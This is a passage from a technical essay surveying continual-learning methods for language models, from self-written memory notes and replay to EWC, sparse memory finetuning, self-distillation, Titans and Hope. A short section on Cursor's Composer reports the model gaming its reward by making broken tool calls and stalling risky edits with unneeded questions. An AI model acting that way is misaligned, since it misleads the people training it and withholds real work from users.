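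Finally, the opponent may change, and following the note makes the change harder to detect. If the model defends after every pass and no attack follows, either the defence worked or the note is out of date, and the model can't tell which without risking another defeat.

Anthropic's Pokémon test includes a case in which a wrong note misled Claude. The player has to cross a cave from west to east, and a ledge near the western entrance drops the player back onto the road they came from. Claude had written that a building beside this entrance was on the eastern side, so each time it left the building it acted as though it had already crossed the cave. It fell off the ledge three times, then walked back to the previous town. In the other version of the run, Claude "dreamed" first, which meant comparing its notes with the word-for-word log of the session, and it found and fixed the error. It then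 went straight back into the cave and reached the next city in just under 2,000 steps.

### Notes that get worse as the model revises them

The dreaming run could correct its note because the log still existed. Many memory systems keep only the lessons and rewrite them after every task. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that this often makes a model worse.

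Their clearest test used 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve every time without any memory. They gave it the same puzzles with the correct solutions and had it update its notes after each one. After ten rounds, it solved 52.6% of them. When the model instead wrote its notes from all the solutions in one pass, it still solved every puzzle, so the drop came from repeatedly revising the notes rather than from bad information or an inability to summarise it.

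Zhang and colleagues found three faults in the notes. Models grouped unlike tasks together. They also dropped the conditions under which a lesson holds. In a simulated household, for example, lessons about picking up an object and putting it somewhere misled the model when it had to clean the object first. And when the tasks were very similar, the notes fitted those exact tasks and failed on simple variations. That last fault closely resembles KataGo's trouble with rings, although KataGo's lessons are stored in its weights rather than in written notes.

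To find out which part of the process does the damage, the researchers restricted what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its notes.

| How the model updates its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrites existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only adds notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes notes, but never edits them | 64.0% |
| Only adds notes, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keeps the raw records and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

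Old notes do harm even when the model can't edit them, because it makes new mistakes based on them. Summarising even once also hurts performance, since the model does better with the raw records than with any kind of note.

A better model delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. Zhang and colleagues gave four strong models full control over their own memory for 400 steps. All four improved at first and then got worse, and only Claude Sonnet 5 finished above the level it had reached with no memory. Padding the input to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than four points, so the length of the input did not cause the decline.

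This differs from catastrophic forgetting because the tasks stayed the same while the notes became less accurate. The remedy is also different. When Zhang and colleagues let models choose between keeping a raw record and turning it into a lesson, the models mostly kept the record, and scored about twice as high as models that had to write lessons every time. But Zhang and colleagues don't think this can work indefinitely, because raw records pile up without limit and a learner eventually has to generalise.

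One way to do that more safely is to track the evidence for each lesson. *Holding a Steady Course* (Fan, Steenhoek and colleagues, 2026) describes KEEL, a system that attaches evidence to every claim in its skill files. A new claim usually starts as provisional and becomes confirmed if the model uses it in a later task and the relevant automatic checks pass. If there is good evidence against a claim, KEEL hides it, and a corrected version starts as a new claim. KEEL keeps lessons from failures in a separate list, which helped more than the skills did. KEEL helped four of the five models tested, but the weakest, Claude Haiku 4.5, did worse with it than with no memory. With Claude Opus 4.6, it raised the cost of a task from 19 to 80 cents.

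KEEL depends on having automatic checks for each part of a task. A lost game of Go offers a single check, at the end.

### What frozen models have achieved

The strongest argument for this view is how much models have done without lasting learning. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, posted on LessWrong by djbinder in December 2026, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. *AI #189*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 on a single day, averaging three hours of computing per question.

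These results show that a frozen model can do more than repeat what it learned in training. Within its context, a model can try an approach to a problem, see it fail and use the failure in the next attempt. But it can solve 90 problems this way without learning anything from one that helps with another. A person would become a better mathematician by solving that many, while the model's weights would not change. So the results are good evidence for Amodei's claim that AI can do a great deal without lifelong learning, but much weaker evidence about whether context can provide it.

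Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Even at one token per line, the first version would have been many times too long for the context windows of one or two million tokens that Transformer described in January. At any given moment, most of the proof must therefore have been in written memory, in files outside the model's input, and its parts were still consistent with each other.

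Mathematics is the ideal case for this kind of memory. Once Lean has checked a lemma, the model can rely on it without remembering the proof, and errors can't build up as they did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. No comparable tool can check a note about an opponent's habits, a client's taste or the best way to run a meeting.

### Skills that are hard to write down

Some lessons are hard to put into words. Patel gives the example of teaching someone the saxophone through written instructions, and Zhang and colleagues found some evidence of the same problem in models. A model solved 86% of the problems when they gave it earlier solutions to the same family of puzzles as program code, but only 66% when they gave it the solutions in ordinary language.

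External memory can hold more than written advice, which weakens the objection. A model can store code or the full record of a game and find patterns in it that nobody has described. But these records take up far more space than a rule, so limited room becomes a problem again. A year of work might fit in a store of files, but the model can read only a small part of it at a time and needs a way to identify which part to look for.

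A model may also be limited in what it can learn by reading. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that in-context learning probably recombines concepts the network already has, while changing the weights could build new ones. If so, a frozen model could read a thousand annotated ring games and know that rings are dangerous, yet still miscount the liberties of the next ring. Since a language model can use tools, it might avoid this error by writing a short program to count liberties, which works because the counting rule is exact. No exact rule captures a strong player's sense of which groups will live, and Go programs acquired that sense by changing their weights over millions of games.

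## The view that existing models can keep updating their weights

A third group of researchers would keep updating the weights after release, using existing networks and gradient descent. They think forgetting comes mostly from careless updates. If developers carefully choose what the model trains on, which weights may change and how far its behaviour may shift, an ordinary network should be able to learn new things without losing old ones. Greenblatt took this view in replying to Patel that fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough. Most of the evidence comes from language models with a few billion weights, which are small by current standards.

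### Replay

The simplest method is to keep training on old material alongside the new:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \alpha L_{\text{old}}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how much the old examples count. In the two-weight model, training on task B alone moved the weights from $(1,1)$ to $(3,1)$ and broke task A. If the developer replays A's example with $\alpha = 1$, the first step still moves the weights to $(2,1)$, because the model starts with the right answer for A. That step makes the answer for A too high, so the next step lowers $w_2$ to 0.5. The weights eventually reach $(3,-1)$, which solves both tasks. Any positive $\alpha$ leads to the same point, though a smaller $\alpha$ takes longer.

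Language models can also manage with little replay. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning on one kind of reasoning problem after another. Its final average was 49.9% without replay and 64.5% with a replay ratio of 5%, close to the 65.3% from training on all the problems together. A ratio of 50% did no better than 5%. Replay takes extra computation, but it can be worthwhile. In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a model with 560 million weights and 50% replay came close to the loss of a model with a billion weights and no replay.

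The usual objection to replay is that the store of old material keeps growing. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, called replay impractical for large numbers of tasks for this reason. A language model can store less by generating its own examples. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) describes a tiny model that learned addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn, and forgot none of them when it rehearsed on its own earlier outputs. Developers already combine stored and generated examples. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes mixing some of an open model's original training data with fresh outputs from that model.

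Another way to save effort is to replay only when something is going wrong. *Replay on Demand* (2026) measures forgetting on an old example $x$ as the rise in loss since the original model:

$$\rho(x) = \ell_{\theta_t}(x) - \ell_{\theta_0}(x)$$

Training then brings back old examples when this number rises. This method can detect only forgetting that affects the stored examples, so a skill that none of them uses could disappear unnoticed.

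Replay can make an exploit harder to repair because a model that trains on its own outputs also trains on its mistakes. If it wrongly evaluates rings as safe, its self-generated examples will reinforce that error. KataGo's replay is less prone to this because its old games record real results, but those games contain few rings.

### Penalties on moving important weights

Kirkpatrick and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, wanted to protect old skills without storing old data. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), adds a penalty for moving weights that mattered to earlier tasks:

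$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - a_i)^2$$

Here $w_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, $a_i$ is its value after training on task A, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. $F_i$ is the importance of weight $i$ to task A, roughly how sharply A's loss rises when that weight alone changes. The penalty acts like a spring pulling each weight toward its old value, with stiffer springs on the more important weights.

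The differences in stiffness are essential. Suppose the two-weight model trains on B with an equal penalty on both weights:

$$(w_1-3)^2 + (w_1-1)^2 + (w_2-1)^2$$

Nothing pushes $w_2$ away from 1, and $w_1$ settles halfway between 1 and 3. The result is $(2,1)$, with an error of 1 on each task. Changing the strength of the penalty shifts error from one task to the other, but the total stays at 2.

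| Training on task B | Weights | Answer on A (should be 2) | Answer on B (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | $(3,1)$ | 4 | 3 |
| Equal penalty on both weights | $(2,1)$ | 3 | 2 |
| Replay of A | $(3,-1)$ | 2 | 3 |

EWC would do no better here. Both weights matter equally to A, so $F_1 = F_2$ and EWC again penalizes changes to them equally. The model could solve both tasks by raising one weight and lowering the other, but EWC penalizes each change separately and doesn't account for their effects on A cancelling out. Tracking every pair of weights would fix this, but a model with a billion weights has about half a billion billion pairs.

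EWC works better when a network has spare weights. The weight from a unit active only on B, like the one in the example of Sutton's method, doesn't matter to A, so EWC would put the whole change there. Large networks have many such weights, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues argue that a solution to the new task probably exists close to the old one. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a different fixed way for each task. With plain gradient descent, the network forgot the earlier shuffles, and penalising changes to all weights equally stopped it learning new ones. With EWC, it learned a long series of shuffles with only a modest rise in errors.

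They also trained a program on ten Atari games in turn, where each game added up to one point to its total score, with the full point for reaching human level. The program learned several games with EWC, but with plain gradient descent it never learned more than one, so its total stayed below 1 out of 10.

### Updating only a small part of the model

A developer can instead freeze the original weights and train a small addition. The most common method, LoRA, replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

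$$W' = W + BA$$

and trains only $B$ and $A$, which are long, thin matrices. If $W$ has 2,048 rows and columns, it holds about 4.2 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ can together hold as few as 33,000. Removing the addition restores the old model exactly. But the addition affects every input while it is in place, so it can still damage old skills.

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, restricted the update further. They used a model in which one layer is a table of a million memory slots, each of them a small set of trainable numbers. For each token, the model reads only a few dozen slots. Some slots serve general purposes such as grammar, so training all the slots that a new fact touches still causes forgetting. Lin and colleagues therefore gave each slot $i$ a score:

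$$s(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\,\log\frac{|B|+1}{n_i+1}$$

Here $c(i)$ is how often the model reads the slot while processing the new material, $|B|$ is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison, and $n_i$ is how many of those batches use the slot. With 1,000 comparison batches, a slot that gets 1% of the reads scores 0.069 if none of the batches use it, while a slot that gets 5% of the reads scores zero if all of them do. Training changes only the highest-scoring slots, and changing 500 was enough to learn single facts.

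The researchers then taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time and tested it on unrelated general questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% when all its weights could change, by 71% with LoRA, and by only 11% with sparse updates. The sparsely updated model also learned the new facts at least as well as the others. It needed the memory table from the start of training, but *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) describes adding memory layers to already trained models, again with little forgetting.

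These tests used factual questions, and a fact about one person or place may fit in a few slots. But in almost every position, a Go program estimates which groups will survive, so correcting those estimates could require changing slots that everything else depends on.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

A developer can limit how much the model's behaviour changes instead of limiting which weights change. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning does this without an explicit constraint.

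They compared it with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate answers from elsewhere. The two losses look similar:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\beta}[\log\pi(y|x)] \qquad L_{\text{RL}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[A(x,y)\log\pi(y|x)]$$

In both, $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability the model gives to answer $y$ for question $x$. In supervised fine-tuning, the answers come from an outside source $\pi_\beta$. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and $A$ is positive for answers that score better than the model's other attempts and negative for those that score worse. Training on a model's own current output is called on-policy.

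The researchers trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They tried dozens of settings for each method. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their old abilities.

What predicted forgetting was how far the new model's answers had moved from the old model's on the *new* task. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

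$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y|x)\log\frac{\pi_0(y|x)}{\pi(y|x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the original model $\pi_0$ and the new one $\pi$ agree exactly, and grows as they diverge. In a small experiment with images, it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the weight changes explained at most 58%, even when the researchers adjusted for each weight's importance, as EWC does. In language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation, still a strong relationship.

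In the image experiment, the network had to show whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even one. Suppose the original network sees a smudged even digit and gives probabilities of 0.6 to "2", 0.2 to "4" and 0.2 to "3". Reinforcement learning rewards both even answers, so it tends towards 0.75 for "2" and 0.25 for "4". A supervised data set might label every even digit "4". Both networks end up always right, but the first has moved 0.22 units from the original and the second 1.61. (These figures swap $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ in the formula, as the researchers' proof does. That version predicts forgetting almost as well.)

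Two further tests support this explanation. Reinforcement learning kept its advantage when the researchers trained only on the model's correct answers, so penalizing wrong ones wasn't the cause. Supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when they used the correct labels closest to the network's existing predictions. But the researchers don't know why a large shift on a new task damages old ones, and they haven't tested the relationship in the largest models.

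The same mechanism limits what a model can learn from its own attempts. A model that plays the ring-saving move once in a thousand tries will need about a thousand tries to get one success. In a blind spot, the model gives the right move almost no probability, so it may never find that move.

### A model as its own teacher

Showing the model a correct answer gets around this problem, but ordinary imitation causes forgetting. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, combine a demonstration with on-policy training. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), uses two copies of one model. The teacher sees the question $x$ and a demonstration $c$, while the student sees only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's at each token:

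$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi(y|x,c)}\right]$$

In effect, SDFT moves a lesson from the model's input into its weights. Suppose a language model loses a Go game and a strong player points out in a comment the move that would have saved it. The model can probably choose that move when the comment is in its input. SDFT would train it to choose the move without the comment.

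On a set of tool-use problems, the original model solved 42% unaided, while the teacher, which is the same model shown a demonstration, solved 100%. The teacher also differed from the original model only about half as much as a model trained by imitation did. A single model trained this way on science questions, tool use and medical reasoning, one after another, kept each skill as it learned the next. With ordinary fine-tuning, the earlier skills declined as soon as training switched to a new one.

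They also taught a model about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after its original training data ended. Some questions tested the facts directly, while others required the model to use them indirectly, such as by naming countries that needed humanitarian aid that year.

| How the model got the facts | Direct questions, every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
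| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| Frozen model given the right article | 91% | 100% |

The indirect questions are the more encouraging result, because Go programs failed to apply their lessons to new cases. However, the last row supports the view that written memory is enough, because a frozen model did slightly better when it was always given the right article.

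SDFT takes about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and depends on the model's ability to learn from its input. On science questions, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning for a model with 3 billion weights, but better by four points at 7 billion and seven at 14 billion. Student models sometimes began answers with "Based on the text..." when there was no text, because they had learned the phrase from the teacher model. SDFT also did not fully prevent forgetting.

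In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found worse problems with SDPO, a similar method in which the teacher sees feedback on the student's attempts. They trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, in that order. SDPO raised the score on a mathematics competition from 32.7% to 56.4%, compared with 44.7% for GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. By the end of the sequence, SDPO's mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, and its tool-use score, which started at 48.9%, was 9.9%. GRPO finished above its starting score in every category.

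Both methods train on the model's own answers, so on-policy data can't be enough by itself. SDPO corrects every token, so the student learns quickly but also copies the teacher's quirks. If the teacher's weights follow the student's, the two can reinforce each other's errors. In the mathematics training, when the teacher moved 5% of the way towards the student at every step, the student averaged 65.3% across five tests, below the original model's 67.4%. When the researchers updated the teacher only every ten steps, the student averaged 72.9%. *iSDFT* (2026) describes another remedy, in which the student moves only part of the way towards the teacher.

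### Models that write their own training data

Few lessons come with a good demonstration or a tidy set of questions and answers. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to prepare its own material, much as a student rewrites a lecture as notes. In their method, SEAL, the model reads a passage $C$ and writes a "self-edit" $SE$, such as a list of things the passage implies. An inner loop fine-tunes the model on that text:

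$$\theta' = \text{SFT}(\theta, SE)$$

The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. An outer loop uses the score as a reward to train the model to write self-edits that raise the score.

The original model answered 32.7% of such questions correctly, and training on the passage raised this only to 33.5%. Training on notes the model wrote before the outer loop began gave 39.7%. After two rounds of the outer loop, training on its notes gave 47.0%, slightly better than training on notes from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. The wording of the training text therefore greatly affects what a network learns from it.

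SEAL could in principle automate what Wu did by hand for rings. After one defeat, a program might write positions with larger rings, looser rings and rings around living groups, and train on those. But the outer loop needs a test of which self-edits work. In Zweiger and colleagues' experiments, the questions and answers that came with every passage provided that test. A Go program would need test positions containing rings unlike the one it had just lost to, and finding such positions took the most resources in the Go experiments.

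The method is also slow. Each self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds to test, so one round with 50 passages and five self-edits each would take two to three hours on a single machine. SEAL has no protection against forgetting, and when the model learned passages one after another, its answers about the earlier ones gradually got worse.

### Eight methods on the same model

In each of these results, researchers tested their own method, or a rival's, in conditions they chose. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on one small model, Qwen3-8B. Two of them, GEPA and ACE, improve written instructions without changing the weights. The other six are ordinary fine-tuning, SDFT, SDPO, GRPO and two ways of compressing context, including in-place test-time training. Each stage supplied about 500 examples, so the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning methods had about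 16 update steps.

The first test covered tool use, then finance, then biology. GEPA improved by almost 40% during the finance stage, then lost nearly all of that gain during biology. SDFT was the only method to finish at or above its starting level in all three subjects.

The second test used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. A good learner should replace the outdated facts and leave the others alone. This is more like repairing an exploit than learning a new subject is, because repairing KataGo also means replacing a confident but wrong evaluation. GEPA learned more of the changed facts than any other method, scoring 0.24 out of 1 in the last period, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26, and SDFT's fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO gained 1.6 points on changed facts on average, and 6.2 in its best period, without a matching loss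 elsewhere.

Many of those Wikipedia changes were only formatting, so the researchers repeated the test with a cleaner set. SDFT no longer damaged unchanged facts, which suggests the earlier finding that distillation corrupts old knowledge was mostly an artefact of the data. SDFT also didn't learn the changed facts, consistent with the earlier finding that it updates facts slowly. GRPO and SDPO both reached about 0.22 on changed facts in the last period, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model.

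That second finding conflicts with SDFT's 89% on the 2025 disasters. One possible reason is that the comparison used a modified SDFT, whose teacher was the model from the previous stage. Such a teacher pulls the student back towards what it used to believe. Another is that 16 steps is very little training. (The comparison's version of SDPO also differs from the one that Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested.)

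In the third test, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020 and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. An individual report is little help in predicting this, so the reward was mostly noise. GRPO got worse on both past and future years because it reinforced whichever guesses happened to be right. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%. This is weak evidence of learning, because each year had only 50 test reports and 62% is less than two standard errors above chance.

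The researchers conclude that the right kind of update depends on the kind of change. The implications for Go are mixed. Reinforcement learning was the best at overturning old beliefs without doing damage, but it performs worse when rewards are noisy, and the result of a game is a noisy guide to which move was wrong.

### The overhang argument

The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* gives an optimistic reading of this kind of research. An overhang is built-up ability that one missing technique could release. Today's models know more facts than any person and can work with a 300-page book in their input, but they can't carry what they learn from the input into their weights. The author thinks human-level general AI might arrive much sooner than most people expect if weight updates could do this at scale and no other large obstacle appeared.

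The argument rests mainly on two Google designs, Titans and Hope, in which parts of the network train while it runs. The author admits that the experiments were small. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights and the largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion, though the Google researchers also modified an existing 8-billion-weight model. Giving every user different weights would also be expensive, because providers keep prices down by processing many users' requests together on one set of weights. The author therefore expects the first uses to be updates that many customers share, or custom models for companies willing to pay for training on their own code and documents.

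Seth Herd, a reader who writes about AI alignment, replied that developers could simply fine-tune a model on selected parts of its experience. He thought this might be cheap, but expected new lessons to interfere heavily with old skills. Another reader thought the bottleneck was data. Models train on books and documents, which rarely show someone failing, getting feedback and improving, so they have had little chance to learn how to learn.

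Baseten (2026), a company that runs AI models for other businesses, is more pessimistic. It argues that no published method avoids the trade-off between learning and forgetting in a general-purpose model. It predicts that developers will use many narrow models instead, an outcome that would benefit the company.

SDFT and sparse updates reasonably answer the worry about interference, but only over short sequences and in small models. The point about data is harder to answer. Most of these methods aim to prevent forgetting, whereas the nine-round Go victim lost because what it learned didn't generalise. SDFT's indirect questions and SEAL's rewritten passages are relevant to generalisation, but so far only for facts that someone has already written down correctly.

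### Products that retrain often

A few companies already update models from use many times a day, as Cursor does with its code-suggestion model, Tab. ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale* explains that Cursor uses on-policy reinforcement learning to make the model show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above a target. The model learns to estimate this chance, $p$, and people can set the target through the rewards they choose. If an accepted suggestion earns 3 points, a rejected one loses 1 and showing nothing earns 0, a suggestion is worth making when $3p - (1-p) > 0$, or when $p$ is above 25%.

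Cursor has extended the method to Composer, an agent that carries out longer programming tasks. Cursor describes a roughly five-hour cycle of collecting billions of tokens from users' sessions, turning users' reactions into rewards and adjusting all the weights. The gains were small. According to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's post, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

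Composer also learned to exploit its reward. It sometimes made broken tool calls because a failed call avoided a negative reward, and it put off risky edits by asking unnecessary questions. Further training on the same reward would only strengthen these habits, so someone has to notice them and change the reward.

People also set the conditions for release. *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL* reports that Cursor releases a new version of Composer only if it passes the company's own programming benchmark and other quality checks. GitHub's staff are even more involved in Copilot, a rival to Cursor. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month to suggest edits, and its engineers change the training data, try different base models and work on fixes for particular complaints. GitHub then tests each candidate offline, has its own staff use it and tries it with some customers.

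These products show that companies can keep changing a model's weights without ruining it, at least when the job is narrow and feedback is plentiful, but they don't show that the model learns efficiently. Tab is updated every two hours, and about 33 million requests come in between updates. One programmer who rejects a bad suggestion therefore has almost no influence on the next version, and the mistake will disappear only if many others reject it too.

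## Architectures that change their own weights while running

No existing architecture achieves lifelong learning. Several can change some of their own weights while processing input, without a separate training job, but most discard those changes at the end of each input. Google's Hope comes closest to lifelong learning because some of its parts change slowly enough to retain older material. However, its published tests cover long documents and short series of tasks, not months of use.

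### A layer that trains as it reads

Ordinary attention stores a key and a value for every token, so its memory grows with the input. The test-time-training layer in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024) instead uses the weights of a small neural network as its memory, and updates them with a gradient step as each token arrives. This memory stays the same size however long the input gets.

For each token, the layer computes a key $k$ and a value $v$. The inner loss measures how badly the memory $W$ produces the value from the key, and the layer takes one step to reduce it:

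$$\ell = \lVert Wk - v\rVert^2, \qquad W \leftarrow W - \theta\,\nabla\ell$$

To read the memory, the layer computes a query $q$ and outputs $Wq$. The layer derives both the key and the value from the text, so nobody has to supply correct answers.

Suppose the memory is a single number $W$ that starts at 0, the key is 1, the value is 2 and the step size is 0.25. The gradient is $2(Wk-v)k = -4$, so $W$ rises to 1. If the same pair arrives again, the gradient is $-2$ and $W$ rises to 1.5. Each update halves the remaining distance to 2.

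Now a conflicting pair arrives, with the same key but the value $-2$.

| Update | Pair $(k, v)$ | Gradient | $W$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(1, 2)$ | $-4$ | 1 |
| 2 | $(1, 2)$ | $-2$ | 1.5 |
| 3 | $(1, -2)$ | 7 | $-0.25$ |
| 4 | $(1, -2)$ | 3.5 | $-1.125$ |

The layer has overwritten the first pair. Looking up the key 1 again now returns $-1.125$ instead of 2, which is catastrophic forgetting within four tokens. Overwriting is sometimes correct. For example, if a document moves a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday, the memory should return Thursday. But the update rule treats a correction and an accidental clash of keys the same way.

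A real memory is a matrix with many weights, and each of its keys is a list of $d$ numbers. Two keys at right angles don't interfere, like inputs at right angles in the two-weight model. But at most $d$ keys can all be at right angles to each other, so the keys from a long text eventually interfere.

Researchers call the weights that change during use fast weights and the rest slow weights. The slow weights compute the keys, values and queries. Developers train them before release, in an outer loop that rewards updates that help the model predict text, and then freeze them. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) describes the fast weights as a memory of one sequence, while the slow weights learn how to build and use that memory. *One-Minute Video Generation with Test-Time Training* (2025) explains that the layer trains a new series of fast weights for every input, so nothing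 carries over from one conversation to the next.

### Titans and the forgetting term

Google's *Titans* (2025) adds momentum and forgetting to the update:

$$M_t = (1-\alpha_t)M_{t-1} + S_t, \qquad S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t\nabla\ell$$

Here $M$ is the memory, and the gradient measures surprise, since it is large when the memory predicts the value badly. The momentum $S$ carries part of each update over to the next token, because important details often follow a surprising moment without being surprising themselves. In the one-number example with $\eta = 0.5$ and no forgetting, $W$ goes from 0 to 1 to 2, because half of the first update carries over into the second.

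The forgetting term $\alpha$ is the share of the memory that the model erases at each token. The model computes $\alpha$, $\eta$ and $\theta$ from the text, so it can keep nearly everything while a topic continues and clear the memory when the topic changes. Long retention requires a very small $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ averages 0.001, an entry that is not refreshed falls to 37% of its original strength after 1,000 tokens and to less than 0.01% after 10,000.

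Titans models combine this memory with attention over a limited stretch of text. The version that did best over long distances in the text looks up relevant material in the memory and passes it to the attention layer along with the current passage.

The largest Titans model had 760 million weights and trained on 30 billion tokens. On eight tests of language and common sense, the best versions averaged 52.5%, against 48.6% for a transformer of the same size and 49.4% for test-time-training layers. The paper prints 47.3% for those layers, which doesn't match the eight scores it lists. The difference was much larger in retrieval. In one test that required finding an item hidden in 16,000 tokens of text, test-time-training layers scored zero, the Titans memory alone scored 80.6%, and the memory combined with attention scored 95.2%.

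Google had not released the code for Titans when *Titans Revisited* (Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri, 2025) rebuilt the design from its description, which left several details open. The rebuilt Titans roughly matched a standard model at filling in masked words and did worse than one at recommending films, though removing the memory made it worse at both.

In the test most relevant to lifelong learning, Di Nepi and colleagues also froze everything except the memory and kept training it on news articles. After 50 passes the scores had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and after that they slowly got worse. The researchers suggest that the frozen layers' keys and values no longer suited the changed memory. This is evidence against the idea that attaching a changing memory to a frozen network is enough, but the models were small and their inputs no longer than 512 tokens, so a large Titans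 model might behave differently.

### Hope and parts that change at different speeds

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) describe an ordinary transformer in *Nested Learning* as a system whose parts update at only two speeds. Its attention adapts to every token, while its feedforward blocks, which hold much of what it learned in training, never change after release. They compare this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories and follows the present but can't form new long-term memories.

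Their model, Hope, fills the gap with a chain of feedforward blocks that update at different speeds. A block with weights $\theta$ waits for $C$ tokens, adds up the gradients from all of them and then makes one change:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \sum_{\text{last } C \text{ tokens}} \eta_t\,\nabla L(\theta; x_t)$$

If three blocks had $C$ set to 16, 256 and 4,096, a passage of 4,096 tokens would update them 256 times, 16 times and once, respectively. The fastest block adapts quickly but soon overwrites what it has learned. Something it has lost may remain in the slowest block, which changes only in response to thousands of tokens together. Because training links the blocks' starting weights, the fastest block can recover that knowledge.

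In front of this chain, Hope has a self-modifying version of Titans. In Titans, frozen weights compute the key, the value, the step size and the forgetting rate. In Hope, small memories compute them, and each of these memories also updates as the model reads, so the model can change how it learns as well as what it stores. Every one of them follows the same rule:

$$M_t = M_{t-1}\left(\alpha_t I - \eta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\right) - \eta_t\nabla\ell$$

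Here $\alpha$ is the share that the memory keeps, not the share it erases. The term with $k_tk_t^{\top}$ removes some of what the memory already holds under the current key before the new value goes in. Each memory also generates the value it will try to learn. A system that rewrites its own learning rule can easily become unstable, so *VisionHOPE* (2026), which uses this part of Hope for images, adds a scheme to control the step size.

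Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues trained Hope and the competing models from scratch. The first column of scores below averages the same eight tests as before, for models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens. The other two columns measure retrieval from 16,000 tokens of text in a separate set of models.

| Model | Language and common sense | Finding one hidden number | Finding the right item among similar ones |
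|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 53.4% | 94.2% | 61.4% |
| Test-time-training layers | 55.6% | not reported | not reported |
| Titans, memory only | 56.8% | 75.4% | 8.2% |
| Hope | 58.0% | 78.2% | 14.8% |
| Hope with ordinary attention | not reported | 94.4% | 60.8% |

Hope is the best of these at general language tasks, but a memory of fixed size is still much worse than attention at picking one item out of many. When ordinary attention replaces the self-modifying part, Hope does about as well as the transformer on both retrieval tests. The blocks with different speeds make only a modest difference to language ability. Removing them lowered Hope's score on the reasoning tests from 58.1% to 57.3%.

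The tests of learning in sequence are more relevant here. Behrouz and colleagues converted existing Llama 3 models, the larger with 8 billion weights, by giving their feedforward blocks different update speeds and training them on another 15 billion tokens. The models then learned to sort short texts into categories that arrived in stages. The three data sets covered 150 kinds of request to a digital assistant, 77 kinds of banking query and 70 kinds of encyclopedia article. The converted Hope models were more accurate than both the original Llama models using in-context learning and models trained with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important weights.

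They also gave models material on two little-known languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other, and asked for translations into English. With in-context learning alone, performance dropped to roughly what the model could do from its original training. Hope with three extra levels of memory almost matched the score in-context learning had reached on each language separately, and versions with fewer levels did worse. This is the best evidence for the design because the model had to learn a second language while retaining the first, though two languages are a very short sequence.

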